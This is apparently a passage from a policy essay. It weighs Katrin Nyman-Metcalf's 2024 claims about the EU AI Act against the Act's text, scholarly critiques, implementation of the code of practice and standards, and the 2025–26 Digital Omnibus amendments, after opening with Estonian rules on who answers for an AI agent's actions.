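The bill follows Estonian habit in form, since it amends the existing Public Information Act, but in substance it regulates a tool. It could also help with the 2019 proposal to treat a kratt's actions as its user's, which only works if others can find out who the user is. But Teige (2026) points out in *Estonia’s Code for AI* that it is harder to determine who authorised the action. If an agent buys a ticket that its user never wanted, the code will identify the user, but it will not settle whether the user has to pay.

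## What does Nyman-Metcalf say about the AI Act, and does it hold up?

Nyman-Metcalf spoke well of the AI Act in her March 2024 podcast interview with Plantera. They recorded it shortly before 13 March, when the European Parliament passed the Act, so nobody had yet had to follow the law. Her own answers include five claims that we can now compare with the Act and with later events.

### What does the Act regulate?

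Nyman-Metcalf said that the Act works by "focusing on what the technology does – rather than prescribing specific uses". The first part is right if "what the technology does" means the job someone gives it. The second part is hard to reconcile with Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The annex lists specific uses under eight headings, such as education, employment and border control. The list includes software that watches for cheating in exams, prices life insurance or ranks emergency calls. A bank's system for scoring borrowers is high-risk but its system for detecting fraud is not, even if both use the same technique. The law scholars Smuha and Yeung explain in *The European Union's AI Act* that the Commission can add uses under the existing headings, but adding a heading requires new legislation.

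Perhaps Nyman-Metcalf only meant that the Act doesn't tell companies what to use AI for, which is true. But the list matters, because a harmful use that is missing from it may escape the high-risk duties. Smuha and Yeung add that member states cannot, in principle, fill such gaps with national law. Employment is an exception, because Article 2 lets them protect workers better than the Act does. A provider can also decide that its system poses no significant risk even though the use is on the list, but it has to justify this, and the authorities can challenge it.

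Her description suits general-purpose models better, since the Act regulates them by what they can do, but its first test measures this only indirectly. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Smuha and Yeung call this threshold rather arbitrary, because models below it can also be dangerous and developers keep making smaller models more capable. The Commission can still place a model below the threshold in the group that faces stricter rules.

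### Does it protect individuals?

Nyman-Metcalf thinks the Act is "still fundamentally about protecting individuals". For example, she said it treats toys that could negatively influence children's behaviour as an unacceptable risk.

Article 5, which contains the bans, does not mention toys. The relevant ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to their age, disability or social or economic situation. It applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would probably cover a talking doll that persuades a five-year-old to climb out of a window, but probably not one that nags the child to ask for more accessories, even though that is also a bad influence. So the example is sound, though the ban is narrower than it suggests.

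Protection is also only one of the Act's aims. Article 1 begins with the functioning of the internal market, and the Act rests mainly on the treaty article about that market. Nyman-Metcalf mentioned both aims in the interview. Smuha and Yeung think the Act protects rights too weakly because the market came first. The Act treats AI much like any other product, so it puts duties on companies and gives few rights to the people affected. A rejected job applicant can complain to an authority and ask the employer what part the software played in the decision. But no authority will have approved the software before it went on sale, because its provider certifies it, as most providers of Annex III systems do with theirs.

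Their evidence against self-certification comes from toys. In a 2018 study, Larson and Jordan compared the United States, where an independent body has to verify that toys are safe, with the EU, where manufacturers can usually certify their own. Over two years, toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. But recalls also depend on how closely authorities monitor the market, so some of the difference may reflect better monitoring in the EU.

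Outside certification can fail too. A German certifier approved the French company PIP's breast implants after auditing its quality system, without having to inspect the implants themselves. The implants contained industrial silicone, and about 40,000 women in France received them. It seems that somebody independent has to examine the product, which the Act does not require for most high-risk AI.

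### Does the AI Office involve people earlier?

Nyman-Metcalf expected the AI Office to be "more proactive than previous initiatives like GDPR" and to involve everyone concerned from the start. The best test of this so far is the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

Independent experts drafted the code with the AI Office, a process Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) described in *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* while it was under way. Risto Uuk works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, and Sten Tamkivi is an Estonian technology investor. Around a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on the drafts. The Commission published the code in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Outsiders therefore helped shape the details before the rules took effect,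 as Nyman-Metcalf had predicted.

It is less clear that this improves on the GDPR. Data protection authorities usually publish draft guidance and invite comments, which Smuha and Yeung consider more open than the way private bodies write technical standards for high-risk AI. The code also gives companies less certainty than a standard would. The European Parliament points out that only official European standards give a company a legal presumption that it complies. By October 2026 the Commission had not even requested such standards for general-purpose models.

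In *AI at Risk in the EU* (2025), the economist Judith Arnal draws a different lesson from the GDPR. She argues that the problem is more how authorities apply the law than the law itself. She counts up to 46 data protection authorities, including 16 in the German states, whose interpretations could differ.

Her main example is Meta, which announced in May 2024 that it would train its AI on people's Facebook and Instagram posts unless they objected. It paused the plan in the EU and the UK, which have broadly the same data protection rules. In September it went ahead in the UK after talks with the regulator. The EU's joint board of data protection authorities issued an opinion in December, but still left national authorities to judge each case.

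Because the rules were so similar, the comparison is good evidence that implementation matters. It is only one case, though, and the British regulator never formally approved the plan. A faster answer is also not necessarily better for the people whose posts Meta wanted to use.

The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models, which a single office supervises. But a company selling recruitment software could still get different answers from the national authorities in Tallinn and Lisbon.

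### Should developers take part at every step?

Nyman-Metcalf said the industry's involvement is "essential at every step of the regulatory process" because developers understand the complexities and risks of AI "perhaps better than anyone". She wanted policymakers and civil society to take part too.

Smuha and Yeung worry that companies already decide too much. For example, the provider of software that sorts job applications identifies the risks, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and then declares that its product complies. The applicants, who bear the risk, might judge it differently.

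The same imbalance affects the technical standards that will spell out the Act's general duties. People from large companies tend to dominate the committees that write them. Civil society groups may take part, but this takes a lot of time and money, and most have no experience of standardisation. The experts are mainly engineers and computer scientists, who seldom know much about human rights law. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto the standards.

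Nyman-Metcalf's reason supports asking developers for information at every step, but it does not support letting them decide. If a company knows more about its model than anyone else, regulators need both its information and a way to check it. Uuk and Tamkivi therefore defend independent testing of the most capable models under certain conditions. They cite a survey in which 62% to 87% of experts agreed that such assessments reduce systemic risks, and nearly all thought them technically feasible. Uuk's institute helped run the survey, so it is not entirely neutral evidence. The Act lets providers of these models carry out their own evaluations.

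### Are the rules clear enough?

Nyman-Metcalf warned that overly vague rules may fail to support new technology and leave people without enough protection. She hoped that the Act's emphasis on transparency and risk management would prevent this. So far, her warning has held up better than her hope.

Suppose a provider finds that its recruitment software rejects applicants over 55 slightly more often than equally qualified younger ones. The provider has to reduce the risk to an "acceptable" level, but the Act does not define that level. Providers may therefore hold back a useful product out of caution or carelessly sell one that discriminates. Smuha and Yeung find the same uncertainty in the phrase "risk to fundamental rights" and in the requirement to have a risk management system.

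Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but the only one published by October 2026 covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work. Smuha and Yeung doubt that even a full set would be enough, because the standards bodies' own rules call for objectively verifiable requirements and test methods, while whether someone's rights were breached depends on context and justification. They seem right that a standard can't settle that final judgement, but it could still specify how to measure rejection rates by age and who has to review them.

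Nyman-Metcalf also praised the Act's risk categories as a "general but effective method". This is compatible with her warning about general rules, because a law can have broad categories and precise duties. The AI Act comes closer to the opposite, with a detailed list of high-risk uses and open-ended duties for the companies behind them.

### Does the Act hold European companies back?

Toomas Hendrik Ilves, Estonia's president from 2006 to 2016, told CEPA, an American think tank, that the Act "certainly hasn't helped the EU to become an AI power". He thinks legislators cannot know in advance what AI should be allowed to do, and that some of them don't understand technology well.

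His first complaint, however, was that Europe has no single capital market, and overregulation came second. He recalled that as president he had invited the founder of GrabCAD, an Estonian start-up, for coffee. The founder told him he was about to move to the United States because he could not find investment at home. The founder raised $5–6 million there within half a year and later sold the company for about $100 million. This happened long before the AI Act, so it supports only the complaint about capital.

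Uuk and Tamkivi agree that Europe makes life hard for start-ups but blame national bureaucracy. Registering a company online in Estonia takes ten minutes and about €200, while a founder in Belgium pays more than €1,000 in notary fees and may wait weeks. They argue that cutting AI safeguards would not help with this, because only about ten companies in the world build the most capable models, and those companies can afford to comply.

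That is a good answer to complaints about the rules for the largest models, but it does not cover the high-risk duties, which will also apply to a ten-person start-up that makes recruitment software. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) says the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems.

The Commission's usual defence is that one law is simpler than many. In April 2026, Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs, contrasted "one AI Act for 450 million people" with the differing state laws in the US, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook*. He also said businesses need the security that rules provide. But the EU was already negotiating changes to the Act.

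### What did the Digital Omnibus change?

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The EU handled the AI part separately and quickly so that it could postpone the high-risk duties before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Parliament approved this part on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The proposed changes to the GDPR and other data and cybersecurity laws were still under negotiation then.

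The final text differs from the proposal in several ways:

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Adopted text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the high-risk duties | When standards and other support are ready, but no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | December 2027 or August 2028, whether or not the standards are ready |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | From February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
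| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments encourage it, and companies lose their duty | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any particular level |
| AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images | No new ban | A ban from 2 December 2026 |

The delay was partly due to the missing standards, so it is most relevant to Nyman-Metcalf's warning about vague rules. But more time does not make the duties clearer. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", and White & Case, a law firm that advises companies, also thinks the delay does little to reduce the work.

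"Cosmetic" is too harsh for the amendments as a whole. For example, the Act now leaves machinery largely to separate product rules, and the new ban is a real addition. Legislators added the ban after a scandal involving the chatbot Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers tools built to make such images. A company that sells a general image generator can also break the law if users can easily make such images with it and the company has not taken reasonable precautions.

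The ban supports Nyman-Metcalf's claim that the Act protects individuals, though the same amendments delay the high-risk safeguards for job applicants by 16 months. The ban also makes the Act more specific about uses, contrary to her description. The AI Office's wider powers, which now also cover AI in very large online platforms, should reduce the kind of national disagreement that Arnal criticises. Those powers have less to do with involving outsiders early, and the amendments do not settle how much say developers should have.

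### What effects has the Act had?

Smuha and Yeung did not expect evidence of the Act's effectiveness until the end of 2026, and they assumed that most of its rules would apply from August that year. Evidence about the high-risk duties will now take even longer. Evidence about the earliest bans and the rules for general-purpose models could come sooner, because these already apply.

Nyman-Metcalf wrote in her 2026 report on Estonia that "too little time has passed since entry into force" to comment on any effect of the AI Act. She apparently wrote this before the autumn of 2025, but it is still true of the high-risk duties, which no company has yet had to meet.
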